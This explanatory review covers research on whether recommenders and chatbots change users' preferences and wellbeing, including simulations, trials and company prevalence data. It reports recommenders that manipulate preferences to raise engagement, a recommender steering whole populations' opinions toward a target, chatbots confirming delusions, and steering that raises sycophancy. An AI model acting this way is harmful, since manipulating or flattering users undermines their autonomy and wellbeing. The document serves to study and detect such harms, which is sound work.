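For the test, Carroll and colleagues represented preferences as directions on a circle and started users' preferences near 130°. They made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, especially around 270°. Predictable users are easier to please, so a recommender can raise engagement by moving users' preferences there. The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, and the researchers kept another 2,500 to check its predictions.

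They compared a short-term recommender, which maximised engagement at the next step only, with two long-term ones. One maximised total engagement, and the other maximised the sum of the three scores, which penalised it for shifting preferences.

| Score by | Short-term | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
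| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty produced 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but the items users ended up choosing had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The results show that their scores can detect manipulation, but don't establish that real recommenders manipulate users.

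The scores in the table use the true preference dynamics, which nobody would know for real users. When Carroll and colleagues instead used the learned network to train and evaluate the long-term recommenders, it ranked them correctly but greatly overestimated the total score of the one without a penalty, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the one with the penalty, it estimated 15.15, and the true figure was 15.52. The network was least accurate for the recommender that changed people's preferences most, perhaps because few users in its training data had changed that much.

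Every simulated user also had the same flexibility, a setting for how readily their preferences changed. Users differed only in their starting preferences and in chance, so the experiment cannot show whether the method would identify a susceptible minority. In the main test of forecasts under a new recommender, the network simulated 1,000 users from scratch under the random recommender, without using individual histories, and the researchers compared the overall distribution of preferences with the true one. The close match is good evidence that the method can forecast preferences across a population, but weaker evidence that it can do so for an individual.

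### Susceptibility as a single number

In a simpler model, susceptibility can be one number per user. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences p and each item q as arrows of length one. The user's *affinity* for the item, p·q, runs from −1 for strong dislike to 1 for strong liking. After the user consumes the item, their preferences become

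p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one.

The arrow turns towards an item that the user likes and away from one they dislike. The number η (eta) controls how far it turns, so it measures susceptibility. If a recommender shows the same item t times, the affinity a changes according to

1/a_t² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a_0² − 1)

(The printed proposition has −t in the exponent, but the proof gives −2t.) The table shows users who all start with an affinity of 0.60. In the last column, 5% of them have η = 0.2 and the rest have η = 0.01.

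| Times shown | η = 0.01 | η = 0.2 | Mean of the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.604 | 0.669 | 0.607 |
| 5 | 0.619 | 0.881 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.978 | 0.655 |
| 50 | 0.777 | 1.000 | 0.788 |

After ten showings, the susceptible users like the item almost as much as the model allows. The others would need about 183 showings to reach the same level. Yet the mean preference is only 0.655, which is 0.017 higher than if nobody were especially susceptible. The mean would also be 0.655 if everyone had an η of about 0.015.

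But an analyst who assumed that all users were equally susceptible would make poor forecasts. With η set to 0.015 for everyone, the model predicts a mean of about 0.84 after 50 showings, while the true mean is 0.788. The prediction is too high because the susceptible users contributed much of the early rise and then had almost no room left to change.

Users who dislike the item come to dislike it more. With η = 0.2, an affinity of −0.60 becomes −0.978 after ten showings. If half the users start at 0.60 and half at −0.60, the mean stays at zero while the two halves move toward opposite extremes.

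Carroll and colleagues forecast each user's preferences separately, then aggregate the forecasts to get an overall trend. Their scores are averages, so they could hide a small susceptible group in the same way. But their charts show the whole distribution of preferences at each step, so a cluster of 5% of users near 0.978 would be visible. To identify the users in that cluster, researchers would have to keep the individual forecasts and look at the largest predicted shifts before averaging.

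Individual and collective measures can move in opposite directions. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates shoppers who follow recommendations for an increasing share of their purchases. With most of the recommenders tested, each shopper bought a wider variety of products while the population's purchases as a whole became less diverse. Someone who saw only the collective figure could wrongly conclude that individual tastes were narrowing.

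### Fixed differences that look like change

People who have been unemployed in the past are more likely to be unemployed in the future. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two possible explanations. One is *state dependence*, in which unemployment itself changes people's later chances of employment, for example by eroding their skills. The other is *heterogeneity*, in which lasting, unmeasured differences between people cause the same people to keep losing their jobs. Records of choices on a platform raise the same question. A woman who watches a political video may want more politics because of it, or she may always have liked politics.

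A person's past choice can predict their next one well without affecting it. Suppose half the people in a population choose a certain item with probability 0.9, the other half choose it with probability 0.1, and these probabilities never change. Of the people who choose the item on the first occasion, nine in ten are from the first group, so the share who choose it again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Of the people who decline it at first, only one in ten are from the first group, so the share who choose it next time is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

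If a model's only input were the previous choice, this pattern would look like preference change. The model would predict that getting someone to choose the item once raises their chance of choosing it next time from 0.18 to 0.82, when the real effect is zero. A recommender trained with that model might promote the item to people who don't want it, as a way to change their preferences.

Longer histories help separate the explanations. In the same population, people who chose the item and then declined it have a 0.5 chance of choosing it on the third occasion, and so do people who declined it and then chose it. If choosing the item made people like it more, the second group should usually have the higher chance, because its members chose it more recently. If the order of past choices affects the next one, that is evidence that people changed. But it doesn't show that the recommendations changed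 them, because interest in politics, for example, also rises and falls with elections.

To separate the effect of a recommendation from that of outside events, researchers need variation in what users see that is unrelated to their tastes. Carroll and colleagues' simulated data had plenty of it because, according to their appendix, the recommenders that generated the training histories chose slates without regard to the user's earlier choices. A real platform shows political content mainly to people who already seem to like it, so its records contain little evidence of how that content would affect everyone else. Carroll and colleagues hope that data collected under many different recommenders would be varied enough.

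Even when a network correctly uses the whole history, its estimates can suggest a change in preference where there is none. In the example, the network has no data on a new user at first, so it estimates her chance of choosing the item at 0.5. If she is of the first kind, her true chance is 0.9 from the beginning, but the estimate rises on average to 0.76 after one observed choice and 0.81 after two. On a graph, this would look like a growing taste for the item, although the estimate rises only because the network has more data about her.

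### Averages that match nobody

An average can also change in a way that no individual does. For example, if ten users' interest in politics jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, one user each week, the average rises steadily by 0.06 a week. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly think that each user's interest was rising gradually.

In 1956, the psychologist William Estes warned about drawing conclusions about how individuals learn from a group's averaged learning curve, a common practice at the time. This mistake would matter for protecting users, because a platform that expects slow drift may plan to step in halfway through the change, and a user who changes abruptly has no halfway stage.

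Averaging can distort a curve even when everyone's curve has the same shape. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* describes five people of different ability whose errors increase at the same rate as problems get harder, but start increasing at different levels of difficulty. If the individual curves are S-shaped, their average rises more gently than any of them. Similarly, if users respond sharply to different amounts of exposure, their average response can look weak at every amount.

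Averaging can also hide differences within a single user's forecast, because the forecast combines many simulated futures. If a man has an affinity of 0.9 for conspiracy videos in half of his futures and 0.1 in the other half, his mean forecast is 0.5, which occurs in none of them. Carroll and colleagues average whole probability distributions, so their forecast would keep both possibilities, but a company would lose them if it reduced the forecast to one number.

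Estimates for one person are noisy, so using only individual data is not a complete solution. *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) treats the choice between individual data and averages as a trade-off between the risks of each.

### Short histories and new users

Carroll and colleagues' simulated histories contain ten choices each, which is not many for estimating susceptibility. The two kinds of user in Dean and Morgenstern's model illustrate this. If the chance of a click equals the user's affinity for the item, which starts at 0.60, then over ten showings users with η = 0.2 click 8.3 times on average and users with η = 0.01 click 6.2 times.

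A platform might flag everyone who clicks at least nine times. This rule would flag 46% of the susceptible users and 6% of the others. But the others are 95% of the population, so only about three in ten flagged users would be susceptible.

The rule also cannot distinguish users who changed from users who always liked the item. A user with a constant affinity of 0.83 would also average 8.3 clicks. The timing of the clicks provides some evidence, because susceptible users click more often in later showings. But they average only one more click in the last five showings than in the first five, and chance typically shifts that difference by about one click in either direction.

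Carroll and colleagues' network starts from only the pattern in its training data, so it makes the same forecast for every new user under a given recommender. Its forecasts become more personal as a user's choices accumulate, as they do with partial pooling. A rare, highly susceptible user therefore looks ordinary at first and may already have changed by the time the records show otherwise.

More data can also arrive too late because, as Dean and Morgenstern point out, a recommender learns about preferences by showing items, and showing them changes the preferences. In one version of their model, η also shrinks with every item, so people become less sensitive over time. An estimate from a user's first weeks would then overstate how susceptible they are later, while an estimate from later records would not cover the period when they were easiest to influence.

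Users with varied interests may be harder to model. *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?* (2025) measures a recommender's uncertainty about each user and compares it with how much successive items in the user's history differ. Uncertainty tended to be higher for users with more varied histories. The plot of this relationship divides users into four equal groups but omits the group with the most varied histories because its results were too unstable. Users with varied histories are not necessarily susceptible to influence, since a person can alternate between football and cooking for years without changing. But people whose preferences are shifting quickly would probably have varied histories too, so leaving out that quarter of users may exclude many of these people.

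### Different rules for how preferences change

A user's η has a clear meaning only if Dean and Morgenstern's update rule is roughly correct. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, describe three alternatives based on findings in psychology:

- *Mere exposure*: people come to like what they see often, even if they disliked it at first. Preferences move a fixed fraction γ of the way towards each item.
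- *Operant conditioning*: preferences move towards an item that was better than the user expected and away from one that was worse.
- *Hedonic adaptation*: preferences drift back to a personal baseline, whatever the recommender shows.

The choice of rule can reverse a forecast. Under mere exposure with γ = 0.1, a user who starts with an affinity of −0.60 would reach about 0.44 after seeing the item ten times. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule with η = 0.2, the same user would fall to −0.978. The user is susceptible under both rules, but a warning that repeated exposure will make them like the item would be correct only under mere exposure.

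Curmei and colleagues criticise Carroll and colleagues for basing their simulated users on an economic theory, in which people choose convenient preferences, without discussing whether the theory applies to recommender systems. This is a fair objection to the test with simulated users, but it does not apply in the same way to the method, which learns from data how preferences change instead of assuming it. Curmei and colleagues did not fit their own rules to real users either, and leave this to future work.

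### Models with personal or uncertain sensitivity

Later models treat susceptibility in several ways. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) model a recommender that learns from users but wrongly assumes that their preferences are fixed. They approximate the mean behaviour of the users and the recommender, and find that recommenders that experiment less can polarise users more. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) includes a parameter for the strength of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour content that fits one's existing preferences.

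*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) gives each user i a personal resistance to change, λ_i. The user's next opinion is λ_i times their initial opinion plus (1 − λ_i) times the weighted average opinion of the people who influence them. If the initial opinion is 0 and that average is 0.8, a user with a resistance of 0.9 moves to 0.08, and one with a resistance of 0.2 moves to 0.64.

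A recommender that wants to influence people may not need to know such personal values. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, study a recommender that steers everyone's opinion towards a target of 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. In their model, a person's opinion moves towards a mixture of their neighbours' opinions and their response to the recommendation. If the person's opinion is x and the recommendation is u, the response is

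u × exp(−α(u − x)²)

A recommendation far from a person's current opinion has little influence on it. The sensitivity α sets how quickly this influence decreases with distance, so a person with a larger α accepts a narrower range of recommendations.

Grünter and colleagues assume that the recommender is given only a range for α. They prove that it can still bring everyone to the target by using the largest α in the range, which leads it to recommend opinions only slightly ahead of each person's own. In one simulation with 20 people, the range was 3 to 10 and the true value was 7. For a person at 0.60, a recommender that uses 10 recommends 0.67, and the response is 0.65, which pulls the person towards the target. If it uses 3, it recommends 0.81, and the response is just under 0.60, so the person makes no progress.

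This result suggests that users may not be safe just because platforms can't measure their susceptibility. In the model, a recommender that doesn't know α can still move the whole population in small steps, but it takes longer. The proof requires that everyone has the same α, however, and Grünter and colleagues leave individual values of α to future work. Their model also assumes that the recommender can see each person's current opinion exactly, whereas a real platform would have to infer it from choices.

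## Heavy users of ChatGPT and rare harms in chat records

Companies that run chatbots have records of what people tell the chatbots, often about their feelings, relationships and plans. Their researchers can count how often users seem lonely, dependent or deluded, and can find the small groups of users in which these signs are concentrated. Determining whether the chatbot caused these signs is much harder.

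### Emotional conversations are concentrated in a few users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations as part of a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, with "power users", who on at least one day were among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages. To protect privacy, a language model rather than a person searched the conversations for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or ChatGPT calling them by pet names.

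Every cue was more common among power users, and some were more than twice as common. But power users varied widely. Among about 6,000 who spoke mostly English, the majority showed most cues rarely or never. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each cue, so the rankings do not show whether the same people ranked highest on all of them.

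Phang and colleagues also followed these users for up to three months and fitted a straight line to each person's daily rate of each cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. Some lines would rise by chance even if nobody changed. Where the change was real, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else had caused it.

A survey of 4,076 users found only small differences between the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not. One question was about a preference shift, namely whether using ChatGPT had changed how much people wanted to interact with others. But users had to judge this effect on themselves, and they chose whether to take the survey.

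### A four-week trial

The second part of the project was a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who completed the study averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

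The trial randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. It also randomly assigned one of three kinds of conversation: personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the participant liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4
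- socialising with other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as distress at being without it, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life, from 1 to 5.

By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues note.

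### What the trial shows about voice and topic

On the platform, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more of these cues. They conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. From the platform data alone, one could easily have concluded that voice caused the difference.

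Fang and colleagues also report that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. Loneliness was 0.04 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.03 lower with the engaging one, and dependence was 0.07 and 0.11 points lower, respectively. Personal conversations led to 0.03 points more loneliness than open-ended ones, but 0.06 points less dependence.

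These figures are less reliable than they look, partly because the researchers adjusted them for time spent chatting, which the version of ChatGPT itself affected. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day and people with text for 4.4. Someone who types for six minutes a day may be a keener user than someone who talks for six minutes, so comparing them no longer compares randomly assigned groups. The adjustment also removes any effect that a voice has by getting people to chat for longer. To estimate the full effect of the voice, the researchers would have to compare everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to text, regardless of how long they chatted.

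The p-values also seem too small. For the neutral voice's effect on loneliness, the paper reports p = 0.005. About 327 people used each version, loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, and starting scores predicted final ones with a coefficient of 0.88. If final scores were about as spread out as starting ones, the standard error of the difference should be about 0.03, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. The same calculation for dependence and problematic use gives standard errors about twice as large as the published p-values imply. This could happen if the analysis treated four weekly measurements from one person as coming from four people. With the larger standard errors, the lower dependence with the engaging voice would still be significant, at about p = 0.003, but the differences in loneliness would not.

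Two features of the design may also have concealed effects on the most susceptible people. Six in ten recruits did not complete the study, and the chatbot may have upset some of them. The study first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so anyone who became attached within days would already have had a high starting score.

### Why heavy use is a separate question

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time. In the highest tenths, socialising fell, and dependence and problematic use rose. Across all participants, time spent correlated with the change in socialising at −0.22, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

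The trial assigned the voice and the topic, but people chose how long to chat beyond the five-minute minimum. Long conversations may have replaced time with friends. People who were becoming isolated may have turned to ChatGPT because they had nobody else to talk to. Loneliness and use may also have increased each other, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both.

Adjusting for starting scores removes only differences that existed at the start. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves away in the second week of the study. She becomes lonelier and begins chatting with ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day. Because her starting score was ordinary, an analyst who adjusts for it would still attribute her extra loneliness to the chatting, although she might have been even lonelier without it.

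Several designs could help to separate these explanations:

- **Random limits.** Researchers could randomly assign people to no chatbot, ten minutes a day or an hour a day. This would measure the effect of the amount directly, provided that people kept to their limits and did not switch to another chatbot.
- **Random encouragement.** Researchers could send reminders to a random half of users and compare the two halves. This would estimate the effect of extra use on people who chat more because of a reminder, who may not resemble the heaviest users.
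- **Random days.** As with social media, blocking the chatbot on randomly chosen days would suit only effects that wear off quickly.
- **Repeated surveys.** Researchers could test whether a rise in use usually comes before a rise in loneliness or after it. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* uses a design of this kind, with three waves of questionnaires and an adjustment for depressive symptoms in each wave. This is weaker than random assignment, because an unmeasured event can still affect both.

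The voice assignment in the trial changed how long people chatted, but it cannot serve as random encouragement because a voice might affect loneliness through its tone as well as through the extra minutes. The data cannot separate the two effects.

### Who fared worse

Fang and colleagues also found characteristics that predicted worse outcomes. People who tended more strongly to become attached to others ended the month lonelier, as did people who avoided their own emotions. People who had previously used companion chatbots such as Replika or Character.ai became more dependent.

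These results do not show who was susceptible to ChatGPT. People who form strong attachments might have become lonelier that month anyway, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

The trial can show whether the version of ChatGPT mattered more for some people than for others. People who were already highly dependent after the first week ended the trial less dependent if they used the engaging voice than if they used text. Each voice user randomly received a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, so the researchers could also test whether matching the participant's gender made a difference. People with a voice of the opposite gender ended up 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent than those with a matching voice. Those are large differences for this trial, but the researchers found them while exploring many characteristics, so they need confirmation.

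Starting scores can also be misleading. People who socialised least at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, and heavier use went with a decline in socialising. Yet this group tended to socialise more by the end. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be *regression to the mean*: some people with very low scores were having an unusually bad week, and their next scores would tend to be higher whatever they did. A company that offered help to its loneliest users and then saw them improve could easily credit the help for a change that might have happened anyway.

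### Surveys of companion-app users and of the public

The participants in the trial were mostly new to companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 adults who had used one at least weekly for a month or more. How often people used it did not correlate significantly with their loneliness, and the correlation between session length and loneliness was only 0.10.

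Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that explained about half the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but usage did not. If long sessions lead to problematic use and problematic use makes people lonely, a model that includes problematic use will show no direct link between sessions and loneliness, even though the sessions are the original cause.

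The weak correlation could also hide opposite effects. Liu and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the respondents into seven types. The published version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (2025), reports that some users gained social confidence while others risked further isolation. But the algorithm always produces as many groups as researchers request, and it sorted people partly by their psychological and social characteristics, so differences between the groups do not show that the chatbots affected them differently. The survey also left out people who had stopped using their chatbot, perhaps because it made them feel worse.

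Much larger surveys have the same problem with cause and effect. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in January 2026, covers 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used generative AI daily. Daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression, and the association was stronger among younger people. If 20% of other people had at least moderate depression, 30% greater odds would mean that about 24.5% of daily users had it.

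Whether a study finds a link between AI use and psychosis-like experiences can depend on how it defines use. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* reports a survey of 952 people that measured distress from psychosis-like experiences. People who had used generative AI scored 13.9 and people who never had scored 13.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the 13% of users who used it several times a day scored 21.8, compared with 12.7 for the other users.

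The purpose of use can matter as well as its frequency. Among the Chinese university students in *Beyond Frequency*, overall use had almost no association with depressive symptoms. Searching for information was associated with fewer symptoms, and chatting for companionship with slightly more.

### Weekly counts of rare emergencies

Researchers can learn almost nothing about outcomes as rare as psychosis from a trial of 981 people. If 0.07% of people showed signs of it in a given week, the trial would include fewer than one such person on average. Company records cover enough people to count these cases.

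*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, gives estimates for ChatGPT as percentages. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The counts below are OpenAI's percentages multiplied by that number, and The Decoder also reported them.

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
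|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together, because some people appear in more than one. OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can change such estimates considerably, and that later figures may not be comparable.

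One reason is false alarms. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would flag about 504,000 people correctly and 799,000 wrongly. A stricter classifier would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more who are in danger.

A weekly share also does not show how many people are affected over a longer period. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. The first case would call for long-term help for a small group, and the second for help that reaches almost anyone during a brief crisis.

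OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced undesirable responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%. This figure measures ChatGPT's behaviour, not users' health, which may have improved much less or not at all.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They could seldom tell from a single conversation what someone truly values, so they mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could disempower someone.

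A version of Claude rated each conversation from none to severe on three kinds of disempowerment potential. Severe reality distortion includes confirming a user's delusions. In severe value judgement distortion, the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, and in severe action distortion, they hand over many decisions in different parts of life. Claude also rated four *amplifying factors*, which are not disempowering themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study.

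| Rating | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| *Amplifying factors* | | | |
| Vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to the chatbot | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
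| Reliance on it for daily life | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating it as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The severe rates are sensitive to small rating errors. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure accepts a "severe" rating where a person would have said "moderate". If Claude mistakenly rated just 2% of the moderate cases of action distortion as severe, that alone would produce a severe rate of about 1 in 6,000. Some conversations flagged for treating the chatbot as an authority had the roles reversed, with users telling Claude to call them "Master".

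Potential and actual disempowerment both became more common as the amplifying factors became more severe. This may help to identify people at risk, but the same model rated the amplifying factors and disempowerment from the same text. A long conversation about a painful breakup gives it more chances to find both vulnerability and bad advice. Disempowerment potential also varied by topic. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

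Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. In 0.018%, they had taken actions that conflicted with their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers found no actual cases of value judgement distortion, the category closest to a preference shift. They caution that this is weak evidence that none occurred, since people may not notice such a change or mention it to Claude.

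### From conversations to people

OpenAI counted users, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. Suppose 100,000 people have 13 conversations each, and 1,000 of those 1.3 million conversations are severe, a rate of 1 in 1,300. If each severe conversation involves a different person, 1% of users have one. If 100 people have ten each, only 0.1% of users are affected, but ten of the 13 conversations each of them has are severe.

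Heavy users also count for more in a sample of conversations because they have more of them. Even a low rate can affect many people over time. If every conversation carried an independent risk of 1 in 1,300, someone who had 1,300 conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one severe one. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so their data cannot show whether many people had severe conversations rarely or a few people had them repeatedly. Anthropic says studying individual users over time could help it recognise sustained patterns.

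### Why prevalence is not an effect

Even a perfect count of people with symptoms would not show how a chatbot affected those symptoms. Some of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT. The chatbot might have caused none of these cases or many of them, and it might have prevented others, which the count would not include. Comparing the 0.07% with the rate in the general population would not settle this, because people who are unwell may be more or less likely to confide in a chatbot.

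Some records contain better evidence than others about whether Claude caused a harm. When someone sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it at once, Claude clearly contributed to the wording, although the person might have sent something equally hurtful without help. Claude's effect is harder to judge when it agrees with a man who already believes that his neighbours are spying on him, because his belief might have hardened just as much without the conversation.

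A company could estimate part of the effect by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot, one of which might challenge delusions more firmly. Reliably detecting a fall in a weekly rate from 0.084% to 0.07% would require about 620,000 users per version, which is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and consent to experiments on emotional well-being, but the people who agree may differ from those most at risk. The company would also need to measure health outside the chat, because users whom the firmer version contradicts may stop telling it about their delusions, which would lower the rate in the records even if nobody were better.

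## A month of conversation with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The four-week ChatGPT trial randomised the chatbot's voice and the topic of conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the chatbot's manner, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They also collected ratings from the same people throughout the month, so they could look for individuals who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

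### Setting the strength of the behaviour

The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a *steering vector* to change how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B replied. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to that one. They trained this vector on thousands of pairs of replies, so that adding it made *relationship-seeking* replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. Relationship-seeking replies include humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

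A multiplier, λ, controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship. The trial set it to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual, at −1 it was coldest, and at 1 it was warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and found that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own at λ = 0.28.

Written instructions could also make a model friendlier, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner, models with written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered model moved by less than 0.25. However, the vector also increased *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the warmer versions' effects may therefore come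 from their agreeing with people more.

The main study enrolled 2,028 UK adults through Prolific, in a sample matched to the population by age, gender and race. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person used, whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot had access to summaries of their earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the arms.

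Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence than comparisons within each.

### The average results

The main comparison is between the two warm versions (λ above 0) and the two cold ones (λ below 0), with about 800 people in each group.

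| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.05 | −0.04 to 0.13 |

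In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from people growing tired of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19. The moderately warm version was more popular than the warmest one.

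Meanwhile, people grew sadder when each week's conversations ended. Their Friday ratings of this sadness, called *separation distress*, rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. The ratings were also 6 points higher with the warm versions. Yet people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on.

The answers about future companionship are the closest measure of a preference shift. The researchers asked the question before and after the month and adjusted for the first answer. They also assigned the chatbots at random, so the result can't be explained by keener people choosing the warmer chatbot. Discussing emotional topics rather than policy raised the answers by a further 7.4 points. When people had only one session, neither the chatbot's manner nor the topic had a detectable effect a month later. The chatbot's memory did not affect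 how much people liked it.

The health results rule out a large average effect, but not large effects on a few people. The interval for emotional health extends down to −0.10, which would be the average effect if 10% of users worsened by one standard deviation and nobody else changed. By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being, but its participants chose how much they used the chatbots.

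The conversation topic had a small effect on emotional health. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters scored 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy (interval 0.02 to 0.17). But compared with the single-session study, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. If that comparison is fair, emotional conversations did no harm on average, but the people who had them missed a benefit they would have got from discussing policy.

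### Four profiles of wanting and liking

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) describes addiction-like patterns in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The idea comes from addiction research, which distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to repeat it. The two usually change together, but a gambler may feel a stronger urge to play as the games become less fun.

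The averages can't show that any one person came to like the chatbot less and want it more. Half of the users might have grown bored with it without wanting it more, while the other half came to want it more and enjoyed it as much as ever. Average liking would then fall and average wanting would rise, although no one had changed in both ways.

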